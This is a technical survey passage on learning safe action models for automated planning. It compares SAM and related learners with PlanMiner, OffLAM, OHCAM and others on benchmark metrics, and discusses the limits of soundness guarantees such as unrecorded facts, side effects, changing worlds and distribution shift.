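Stern, Lamanna and colleagues, in *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms*, give the example of a model whose preconditions for unloading are that the truck and the package are both at the place. The correct preconditions are that the truck is at the place and the package is on the truck. Each list has two literals and they share one, so both scores are one half. But a package at the place is never on the truck, so the model allows unloading only when it is impossible.

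Semantic scores compare what the models permit. Let app(a) be the set of test states where the learned model allows the action, and app\*(a) the set where the action is really possible. Then

semantic precision = |app(a) ∩ app\*(a)| / |app(a)|

semantic recall = |app(a) ∩ app\*(a)| / |app\*(a)|.

The faulty unloading action scores zero on both, if the test includes a state that the model allows.

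For a safe model, app(a) is a subset of app\*(a), so their intersection is app(a) and precision is always 1. Recall is |app(a)| / |app\*(a)|, which falls when needless restrictions exclude test states where the action is applicable. If the model never allows the action, precision is zero divided by zero, which researchers count as 1, and recall is 0. SAM's syntactic recall, by contrast, is 1 because SAM keeps every real precondition, while needless preconditions lower its syntactic precision.

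Semantic precision also depends on the choice of test states. To test numeric learners, Mordoch and colleagues combined the trajectories of the test problems with 200 random actions per problem, a quarter of which were impossible. At least three quarters of the tested actions were therefore possible, so a model that allowed every action would have a precision of at least 0.75 over the whole test set.

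Coverage is the share of test problems that a planner solves with the learned model. It takes longer to compute, and it counts a problem as unsolved whether the planner returns a plan that fails or no plan at all, so a safe learner gets no credit for the failures it avoids. Stern and colleagues therefore also report the share of problems for which the planner returns a false plan, meaning one that cannot be executed or does not reach the goal.

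### SAM and FAMA

In 2021, Juba and colleagues made the first comparison of SAM with another learner, FAMA, which guarantees only a consistent model. They generated problems in twelve competition domains, solved them with a planner that had the real model, and gave each learner the resulting triplets one at a time. Both learners recovered the real model in every domain. SAM needed one trajectory in all but Parking, where it needed two and FAMA needed three or four.

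| Largest problem in the domain | Triplets for SAM | Triplets for FAMA |
|---|---|---|
| Floortile, 5×4 floor | 16 | 52 |
| Blocks, 14 blocks | 42 | 72 |
| Parking, 14 cars | 72 | 98 |
| Transport, 15 packages | 24 | 30 |
| Hanoi, 6 disks | 3 | 3 |

Juba and colleagues stopped each run as soon as the learned model was equivalent to the real one. A real user could not do this, because the check requires the real model, which the user is trying to learn. Stopping then also favours FAMA, which may later add irrelevant literals or remove correct ones. Once SAM has found a correct model, further accurate records never change it.

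### N-SAM and PlanMiner

PlanMiner learns numeric domains without a safety guarantee. It learns preconditions by classification and effects by symbolic regression, an evolutionary search for formulas. Mordoch and colleagues compared it with N-SAM and N-SAM\*, which can also use actions with few records. They used planners to solve 100 problems per domain, then trained on 80 and tested on the other 20, across five splits. They gave each learned model to two planners in turn, and each planner had up to 30 minutes per problem.

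The table shows the semantic scores for preconditions when the learners had the most training data. N-SAM and N-SAM\* had the same recall at that point, and their precision was always 1. The last two columns describe the plans over the whole experiment.

| Domain | Safe models: recall | PlanMiner: precision | PlanMiner: recall | PlanMiner: problems with an inapplicable plan | Higher coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
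| Counters | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 31% | safe models |
| Farmland | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 75% | safe models |
| Sailing | 0.31 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 100% | safe models |
| Zenotravel | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1% | safe models |
| Depots | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4% | mostly PlanMiner |
| Driverlog, linear | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0% | mostly PlanMiner |
| Rovers | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 36% | mostly PlanMiner |

In Farmland, PlanMiner's precision of 0.57 means that 43% of the action applications its model allowed were impossible. The paper describes the 43% as a share of the states where an action should be forbidden, which is a different quantity. The model did not require a farm to have at least one worker before a worker could leave it, or require the two farms to be adjacent. In Counters, PlanMiner's model became more permissive and less reliable with more data, as its recall doubled between one trajectory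 and 80 while its precision fell from 0.99 to 0.83.

In Sailing, a model with a precision of 0.90 still produced an inapplicable plan for every problem. Only one of the domain's eight actions has numeric preconditions. If the score is an average over the actions and the other seven were perfect, that action had a precision of 0.2. The goals probably depend on it, in which case no plan could avoid the error.

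The Zenotravel domain shows how a wrong effect can harm planning. Refuelling sets an aircraft's fuel to its capacity, but PlanMiner learned that it adds the capacity to the fuel already on board. PlanMiner's preconditions scored nearly perfectly, yet the planners using its model declared 95% to 100% of the test problems unsolvable. Mordoch and colleagues attribute this to errors in both the preconditions and the effects.

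PlanMiner also had trouble with larger learning tasks. In Satellite, its model allowed every possible action application after 20 trajectories, but from 50 trajectories on, PlanMiner exceeded its ten-minute limit and produced no usable model. In the Minecraft domain, it crashed with any number of trajectories. The safe learners returned a model there, but its recall was only 0.03 after 60 trajectories.

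The safe models had lower recall than PlanMiner in all seven domains of the table but higher coverage in four, so recall alone did not determine which learner solved more problems. The safe models had lower coverage in Depots and Driverlog, though the NOAM results suggest that planner time-outs may matter more there than low recall. In Rovers, the same results suggest that the restrictions did keep the planner from solving some problems. PlanMiner had higher coverage in Rovers, but planning with its model also produced inapplicable plans for 36% of the problems, and an operator might well consider an inapplicable plan worse than no plan.

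### Needless preconditions

A needless precondition is harmless if it holds in every reachable state where the action is possible. For example, SAM's model of Move requires that the truck is not already at its destination. N-SAM learned the same precondition in Driverlog, which lowered the model's syntactic precision. In Minecraft, the learned actions all require that the agent does not yet have a pogo stick, because every recorded plan ends when the agent gets one. The real actions have no true-or-false preconditions, so the syntactic precision is zero, but the requirement does no harm because a plan needs no further actions after reaching the goal.

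In Rovers, the action of sending rock data to the lander acquired a harmful precondition, that the rover be equipped for soil analysis, because every rover that sent such data in the records had that equipment. A rover without it could also send the data, but the model excludes this. Some actions in Rovers have 88 possible literals about their parameters, so such coincidences are likely, and the learner needs a separate counterexample for each.

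Harmful preconditions are easy to confuse with redundant ones. In the standard Driverlog domain, "empty" means that a truck has no driver aboard, and a truck without a driver cannot move. The precondition "the truck is not empty" therefore seems redundant for driving, although Mordoch and colleagues count it as harmful. The scores are consistent with this reading, because syntactic precision stayed at 0.54 from 20 trajectories to 80, as it would if no valid record could remove the remaining preconditions. The learner cannot distinguish the two kinds because both were true before every recorded execution.

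### Four learners on the same records

Until recently, most papers used their own domains, data and scores. At a 2025 workshop, Stern and colleagues proposed a common benchmark with 20 domains from planning competitions. Each learner receives ten trajectories per domain, generated by following a planner's solution but taking a random action in about one step in five. The documentation of AMLGym, the software that implements the benchmark, now also covers agents that gather their own data and lists tutorials for two conferences in 2026.

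The 2025 comparison included SAM and three learners that lack SAM's guarantee. OffLAM learns from fixed records and assumes that no action requires a fact to be false. NOLAM is Lamanna and Serafini's learner for noisy records, and ROSAME uses a neural network. The table shows each learner's results averaged over the 20 domains.

| Learner | Problems solved | False plans | Domains with every problem solved |
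|---|---|---|---|
| OffLAM | 90% | 10% | 18 |
| SAM | 80% | 0% | 13 |
| NOLAM | 75% | 5% | 12 |
| ROSAME | 54% | 17% | 9 |

ROSAME is at a disadvantage here because it is meant for noisy observations, which this benchmark does not contain, and because Stern and colleagues did not tune its settings.

OffLAM's advantage over SAM comes mainly from its assumption, which is true in all 20 domains. SAM has to keep as a precondition every negative literal that the records have not ruled out, and Stern and colleagues say these needless preconditions are the main reason problems went unsolved with SAM's models. With those models, the planner solved 20% of the problems in Rovers, 10% in Elevators, and none in TPP (purchasing goods) or Nomystery (transport with limited fuel).

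OffLAM solved every problem in 18 domains, but in the other two, all its plans were false. In Goldminer, one action makes a fact false, but that fact was already false before every recorded execution. OffLAM therefore missed the effect, and later steps of its plans failed. SAM missed the effect too, but it kept the precondition that the fact be false, as in the earlier example of the warning light, and so it solved every problem in this domain. The same rule kept SAM from solving any problem in Nomystery, and the ten trajectories don't show whether it will help or hurt in a given domain.

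OffLAM and NOLAM failed in Childsnack because the domain description names a particular object, which only SAM's software supported.

For someone with a new domain, the number of false plans per domain matters more than the average, because OffLAM's plans in a given domain either all worked or all failed. All 180 plans in 18 domains worked, and every plan in the other two domains failed. Two failures in 20 domains is therefore a better estimate for a new domain than a rate based on individual plans, but it assumes the new domain resembles these.

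Recall and coverage are also only loosely connected in this suite. SAM's recall was 0.87 in Elevators, where it solved 10% of the problems, and 0.77 in Satellite, where it solved all of them. Coverage depends on whether the action applications that the model forbids have substitutes. Nomystery has three actions, and SAM's average recall there was 0.67, the score a model would get if it always allowed two of the actions where they are possible and never allowed the third. If every solution needs the third action, a planner using that model cannot find a plan.

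A model that predicts well can still produce bad plans. In Depots, ROSAME's scores for preconditions and effects all rounded to 1.00, yet 20% of its plans were false. Stern and colleagues warn that scores on a fixed set of states can mislead, because a planner may exploit errors in the learned model, as a policy exploits errors in a world model.

Stern and colleagues attribute SAM's lack of false plans to the safety theorem, but they list four domains where injective binding does not hold, so the theorem does not cover them: Childsnack, Goldminer, Rovers and TPP. SAM's syntactic recall fell below 1 only in these domains, which means its models lacked some real preconditions. The absence of false plans in these four domains is therefore a test result rather than a consequence of the proof. The evidence comes mostly from Childsnack and Goldminer, because SAM solved few or no problems in Rovers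 and TPP.

### Conditional effects and exploration

In August 2026, Jewett and colleagues compared their learner, OHCAM, with Conditional-SAM and three other learners. Each learned from 100 actions in six domains. OHCAM collected its data by choosing its own experiments, while Conditional-SAM received trajectories from a planner that had the real model, again with 20% random actions. The test problems were harder than the training problems, and a task counted as complete only if the plan reached its goal without a failed action.

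| Domain | OHCAM: tasks completed | Conditional-SAM: tasks completed | Conditional-SAM: recall of preconditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 96% | 100% | 80% |
| Maintenance | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Miconic | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Briefcase | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Citycar | 70% | 10% | 99% |
| Nurikabe | 96% | 0% | 100% |

Jewett and colleagues give two explanations for Conditional-SAM's poor results. The more convincing one, in their appendix, is that the planner often ran out of time on the long learned preconditions, as Mordoch and colleagues had found in their own tests. Jewett and colleagues also observed this in Citycar. OHCAM keeps the preconditions as short as possible, and when they replaced them with a safe, longer version, the planner timed out on some tasks it had solved before. The last column does not support their first explanation, that Conditional-SAM needs more data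 and learned overly restrictive conditions. Conditional-SAM completed every task in the domain where its recall was lowest, and none in Nurikabe, where its recall was perfect.

The set-up made this problem worse. Jewett and colleagues set Conditional-SAM to allow triggers of up to three literals in every domain, although only Nurikabe has any that long. This gave the learner up to 637,000 hypotheses to check. However, they also made its task easier by specifying the types of the extra objects that an effect may involve.

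OHCAM has no safety guarantee, although its 100% precision in all six domains makes it look as safe as Conditional-SAM. Its high scores came partly from trying actions that might fail. Its choice of experiments was valuable in itself, since other learners also solved more problems with data OHCAM collected than with data from random actions.

In Citycar, Conditional-SAM's precision was 99.9% and its recall of effects was zero. A safe model must have exactly 100% precision, and it predicts every change wherever it allows an action. Jewett and colleagues do not explain these scores, which suggest an error in the software or the measurement, or a domain that violates one of the algorithm's assumptions.

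### Proved bounds and actual data

SAM learned Blocks from a single trajectory, whereas the theorem requires about 1,470 at ε = δ = 0.05. The theorem's figure is based on S = 32, the total number of parameter-bound fluents across the four actions. Blocks has five kinds of facts, and SAM's formula gives 5 parameter-bound fluents each for picking up and putting down a block, and 11 each for stacking and unstacking.

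One reason for the gap is that the proof treats a whole trajectory as one piece of evidence, although a 42-step Blocks trajectory shows several actions many times in different states. Another reason, as with ground actions, is that the theorem also covers sources where a necessary action is rare. If only one plan in 50 uses an action, ten trajectories have an 18% chance of including it, and a learner needs 149 for a 95% chance. The problem generators in these experiments produce tasks whose plans use most actions frequently.

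Stern and colleagues' benchmark includes every action at least once in its training data, so the results do not show how much rare actions hurt a learner's performance. Ten trajectories were still far too few in Nomystery and TPP. The small numbers from 2021 are therefore not a reliable guide to how much data a new domain needs.

N-SAM has no useful worst-case bound, so the only evidence of how much data it needs is its learning curves, which differ widely between domains. Between 40 and 80 trajectories, recall rose from 0.23 to 0.52 in Driverlog but only from 0.32 to 0.35 in Farmland. A user could not have predicted from the first 40 trajectories how much another 40 would help.

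### What planner-made records leave out

In all these comparisons, a program with access to the real model produced most or all of the training data, and the records were complete and accurate unless the researchers added noise. When Jewett and colleagues corrupted up to 40% of the recorded facts, OHCAM's results declined gradually, while the results of the other learners that handle conditional effects fell sharply.

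Planners also differ from human operators in what they choose to do. Stern and colleagues give the example of Barman, a drink-mixing domain in which an agent can either clean a used glass and then fill it, or refill it in a single step. An optimal planner always refills, while a faster, less exact planner may do either, so the researchers used both kinds to get more varied data. A log from one bartender who always cleans the glass would contain no refills, and SAM would leave that action out of the model.

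The random actions also add variety to the training data. Whenever one led to a state from which the goal was unreachable, Stern and colleagues undid it and tried another, so the data contain no dead ends. This method requires a simulator, because when a real machine breaks something, the damage can't be undone this way.

Researchers also discard problems that their planners cannot solve with the real model, so the scores don't measure performance on harder ones. The training and test problems usually come from the same generator, which satisfies the main condition for approximate completeness by design. That condition is not guaranteed when, for example, a company learns a model from last year's deliveries and uses it to plan for a new warehouse.

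The benchmark domains are written in PDDL, so every condition that affects an action is already a fact in the vocabulary, and the simulator applies exactly the rules that the learner assumes. A safe learner's precision of 1.00 in such a domain confirms that the software implements the theorem correctly, but it is no evidence that the theorem's assumptions would hold in a real warehouse, where a worn battery or a wet floor might stop a truck without appearing in the log.

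## What a sound plan does not guarantee

If the log is accurate and the real domain fits the safe learner's assumptions, an agent can execute every plan made with the learned model and will reach the stated goal. The safety theorems do not cover other domains, and they do not show that the stated goal is all that people want.

### Adding ordinary safety rules

Mordoch and colleagues acknowledge in their Conditional-SAM paper that safety "has different definitions in different contexts". But a planner with a safe model can also enforce more conventional safety rules, because the model's predictions are exact.

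Steinmetz and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, study rules that require a formula to be false throughout the plan. Such a rule might forbid any state where the truck is at B with the package aboard. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) instead adds a counter to PDDL that records how many dangers a plan triggers. In its benchmark, a plan is safe only if it reaches the goal with the counter still at zero.

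A rule that plans must obey can refer only to facts in the model. It can also weaken approximate completeness, because the proof relies on the hidden solution to a new problem being a valid plan in the learned model, and the planner cannot use that solution if it breaks the rule. The bound still holds if the people or programs that supplied the trajectories always obeyed the rule, because the hidden solution then obeys it too.

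### Facts that nobody recorded

Suppose the truck's battery was charged before every recorded drive. If the log includes the fact "battery charged", SAM keeps it as a precondition, and the learned model allows driving only with a charged battery. If the log has no such fact, SAM cannot learn the precondition. The planner treats a truck with a flat battery like any other, and a plan that uses it fails at the first drive. More records of successful drives will not correct this, and neither will PI-SAM, which handles only known facts whose values are hidden.

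A plan can also cause the unrecorded problem itself. Suppose a full battery lasts for four drives, and every recorded trip started with a full battery and included at most three drives. By combining steps from different trips, the planner can produce a plan with five. Every step satisfies the learned preconditions, but the truck stops after the fourth drive, even if someone checked the battery before departure.

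*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, argues that any model of a complex real-world setting, handwritten or learned, is inevitably incomplete. An engineer can still reduce the risk by logging facts that might matter, and under SAM's bound this need not require much more data. For example, adding "battery charged" as a property of the truck in the delivery domain raises S from 8 to 11 and the number of trajectories required from 412 to about 543.

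### When the real model has a different form

Aineto and Scala's soundness proof applies only if the real model is one of the models the learner considers.

A clinic may treat a patient only if the patient is an adult or has a guardian's consent. The first record shows the clinic treating an adult without consent, so SAM requires that a patient be an adult and not have consent. This model is safe but very restrictive. The second record shows a child with consent, so SAM deletes both preconditions. The model now allows the clinic to treat a child without consent, so the extra record has made it unsafe.

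The opposite mistake, allowing for preconditions with alternatives when the real ones have none, is less serious. The learned model is still safe, but the learner needs more data. In general, considering too few possible models can make the learned model unsafe, while the only risk of considering too many is that it will be less complete.

| Situation | Result | Guarantee at risk |
|---|---|---|
| SAM meets a precondition with alternatives | it may delete all the alternatives | safety |
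| SAM meets random or conditional effects | it may predict the wrong next state | safety |
| N-SAM meets a machine that works only when cold or hot | it allows the temperatures in between | safety |
| Arithmetic is inexact | the model may allow states just outside the proven ones | safety |
| Conditional-SAM's limit on triggers is too low | it may rule out the real trigger | safety |
| Conditional-SAM's limit on triggers is too high | it needs more records | completeness |
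| PI-SAM never sees a fact on both sides of an action | it never allows the action | completeness |

A log of successes can reveal some wrong assumptions about effects but none about preconditions, because a model without preconditions fits every success. Every learned effect should be true after every recorded execution of the action. If one is not, the action has random or conditional effects, something else interfered, or the log contains an error. SAM does not check this, but an engineer could easily add the check. The first two patients in the medicine example would pass it even though SAM's model omits the allergic reaction, so passing does not prove that a model is safe.

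### Outside events and a changing world

Classical planning also assumes a static world, in which only the agent's actions change anything (*Introduction to AI Planning*, 2024). In *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020) drop this assumption. Their events have preconditions and effects, like actions, but can occur without the agent's consent. In one example, an underwater vehicle must take samples and return while ships cross the area. A ship that moves onto the vehicle's position destroys it, so a plan can fail even when the model describes all the vehicle's actions correctly. Chrpa and colleagues (2024) point out that replanning after an unexpected event cannot guarantee safety, because the event may already have damaged the vehicle.

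Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát look for robust plans, which reach the goal whichever events occur. At each step, their method tracks the facts that events might have changed and allows an action only if no event could have removed one of its preconditions. Like SAM, the method is sound but misses some solutions. Uncertainty grows with every step, so robust plans tend to be short. The agent therefore moves between safe states, which events alone cannot turn into dead ends, and replans only in those states.

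This method needs a model of the events, which SAM does not learn. Events can also corrupt the action model. If a ship leaves a position while the vehicle is photographing it, SAM records the change as an effect of photographing, because the position is one of that action's parameters. A planner could then try to clear the vehicle's route by photographing the ships in the way.

A learned model may also be out of date. Suppose a site starts allowing trucks to unload only when the gate is open. If the gate was open at every recorded unloading, SAM's model already requires an open gate. But if even one old record shows an unloading with the gate closed, SAM has deleted that precondition, and new records will not restore it. The operator has to discard the records from before the change and learn the model again.

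### Side effects of successful plans

Even when every assumption holds, a plan can reach its goal and do harm on the way. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define a side effect as any change caused by a plan that the goal did not explicitly ask for. They distinguish three kinds:

- A **fluent side effect** is a change in a fact that the goal does not mention.
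- A **goal side effect** makes it impossible for another agent to reach a goal that it could have reached before.
- A **policy side effect** stops another agent's particular way of reaching a goal from working, even if another way remains.

The number of facts a plan changes is a poor measure of its harm to others. In the paper's main example, a robot truck has to reach a factory but leaks oil on every cell it touches. A beaver and a raccoon, which have three possible goals between them, cannot enter oily cells. The truck can clean up to three cells. The ordinary plan changes 17 facts as side effects and blocks all three animal goals. Minimising the number of changed facts reduces it to 13 but still blocks all three goals, while minimising blocked goals leaves only one blocked. In a floor-painting problem, the plan with the fewest changed facts blocks a goal that the ordinary plan leaves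 reachable.

To minimise goal side effects, Klassen and colleagues turn the task into a planning problem with costs:

1. The planner reaches the agent's own goal and saves a copy of the resulting state.
2. For each goal that another agent might have, it returns to the saved state and looks for a plan using that agent's actions.
3. If it cannot reach the goal, it can give up at a cost equal to the goal's weight.

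The optimal solution blocks the smallest total weight of goals, where the weights can represent how likely or important each goal is. In the wildlife example, planning this way took 38 seconds instead of half a second. The method considers only what other agents can do immediately after the plan, and does not cover agents that act at the same time.

A safe action model would make the count of fluent side effects exact for every fact in the vocabulary. It would give only an upper limit on goal side effects, because the beaver can carry out any plan the model contains for it but may also have plans the model lacks. This limit requires counting a goal as blocked even if the model contains no plan for it at the start. Klassen and colleagues suggest filtering out such goals, which makes sense with an accurate model. With a restrictive learned model, filtering could remove goals that the beaver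 can reach, and the truck could then block them without this being counted. Protecting other agents therefore also requires good records of what they can do.

None of this protects a vase if the model has no fact for whether it is broken. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, argue that learned models may make incomplete goals more common. When one person writes both the model and the goal, the two usually fit together. But the user of a learned model may not know which facts it contains or what they refer to, such as how small an object must be to count as "small". Untrained users may also expect the planner to apply common sense. The paper lists six situations that can lead to incomplete goals. A safe model prevents only the one in which the model wrongly rules out a side effect, and only for facts in its vocabulary. But a learned model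 with a large vocabulary may reveal side effects that the user had not considered.

Exact predictions would also help an agent that asks for permission. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) proposes that an agent change only the features of its environment that the user has explicitly permitted it to change, and ask about others. Before executing a plan, an agent with a safe model could show the user every recorded fact that the plan will change.

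SAM's conservative preconditions can preserve some of the restraint that people showed in the log. If drivers never entered an occupied loading bay, SAM keeps "bay not occupied" as a precondition for entering, however many trips the log contains, because it cannot distinguish a custom from a physical law. This protection applies only to single actions, so a new combination of permitted actions can still cause harm that no driver would have caused.

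### The cost of the plan

A safe plan can be much longer than necessary. If ten places lie on a ring road and every recorded truck drove clockwise, a plan based on a learned model of ground actions takes nine drives to reach the next place anticlockwise, instead of one. With 100 places it takes 99, so there is no fixed limit on how many times longer than the shortest plan a safe plan can be. Lifted learning avoids this if both directions are instances of the same action, but not if the shorter route needs an action that never appears in the log.

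The completeness proofs do imply a limit on plan cost relative to past behaviour. The hidden solution to a new problem is usually a valid plan in the learned model, so a planner that knows the action costs and always finds a lowest-cost plan will usually return one that costs no more than that solution. A company whose drivers choose efficient routes can therefore expect plans at least as efficient in most cases, but the guarantee is weak if its drivers always take long routes. The experiments with Conditional-SAM provide no evidence on this point, because Mordoch and colleagues ignored action costs.

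### When the problems change

Stern and Juba assume that new problems come from the training distribution, as do Juba and colleagues. If the problems come from a different distribution, approximate completeness may no longer hold, but soundness still does.

Suppose 2% of a company's deliveries need refrigeration, and the learned model fails on all of them but solves everything else. Its 2% failure rate is within the limit of ε = 5%. If a new customer raises the share of refrigerated deliveries to 50%, the model fails on half of all problems, even though the model and the way the actions work are unchanged.

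If the distribution of problems shifts after training, but no problem becomes more than c times as likely as before, the failure rate is at most cε, where ε is the original limit. With c = 2, a limit of 5% becomes 10%. If the new distribution includes kinds of problems that never occurred in the training distribution, no finite c exists, so there is no such limit.

An operator can notice this loss of completeness without any plan failing, because the planner reports "no plan found" more often. Trajectories from the changed mix of deliveries can then improve the model. A violated assumption may produce no such warning. If the company moves its trucks to a warehouse with steep ramps, and the vocabulary has no facts about slopes, the planner may find plans as often as before while the trucks stall on the ramps.
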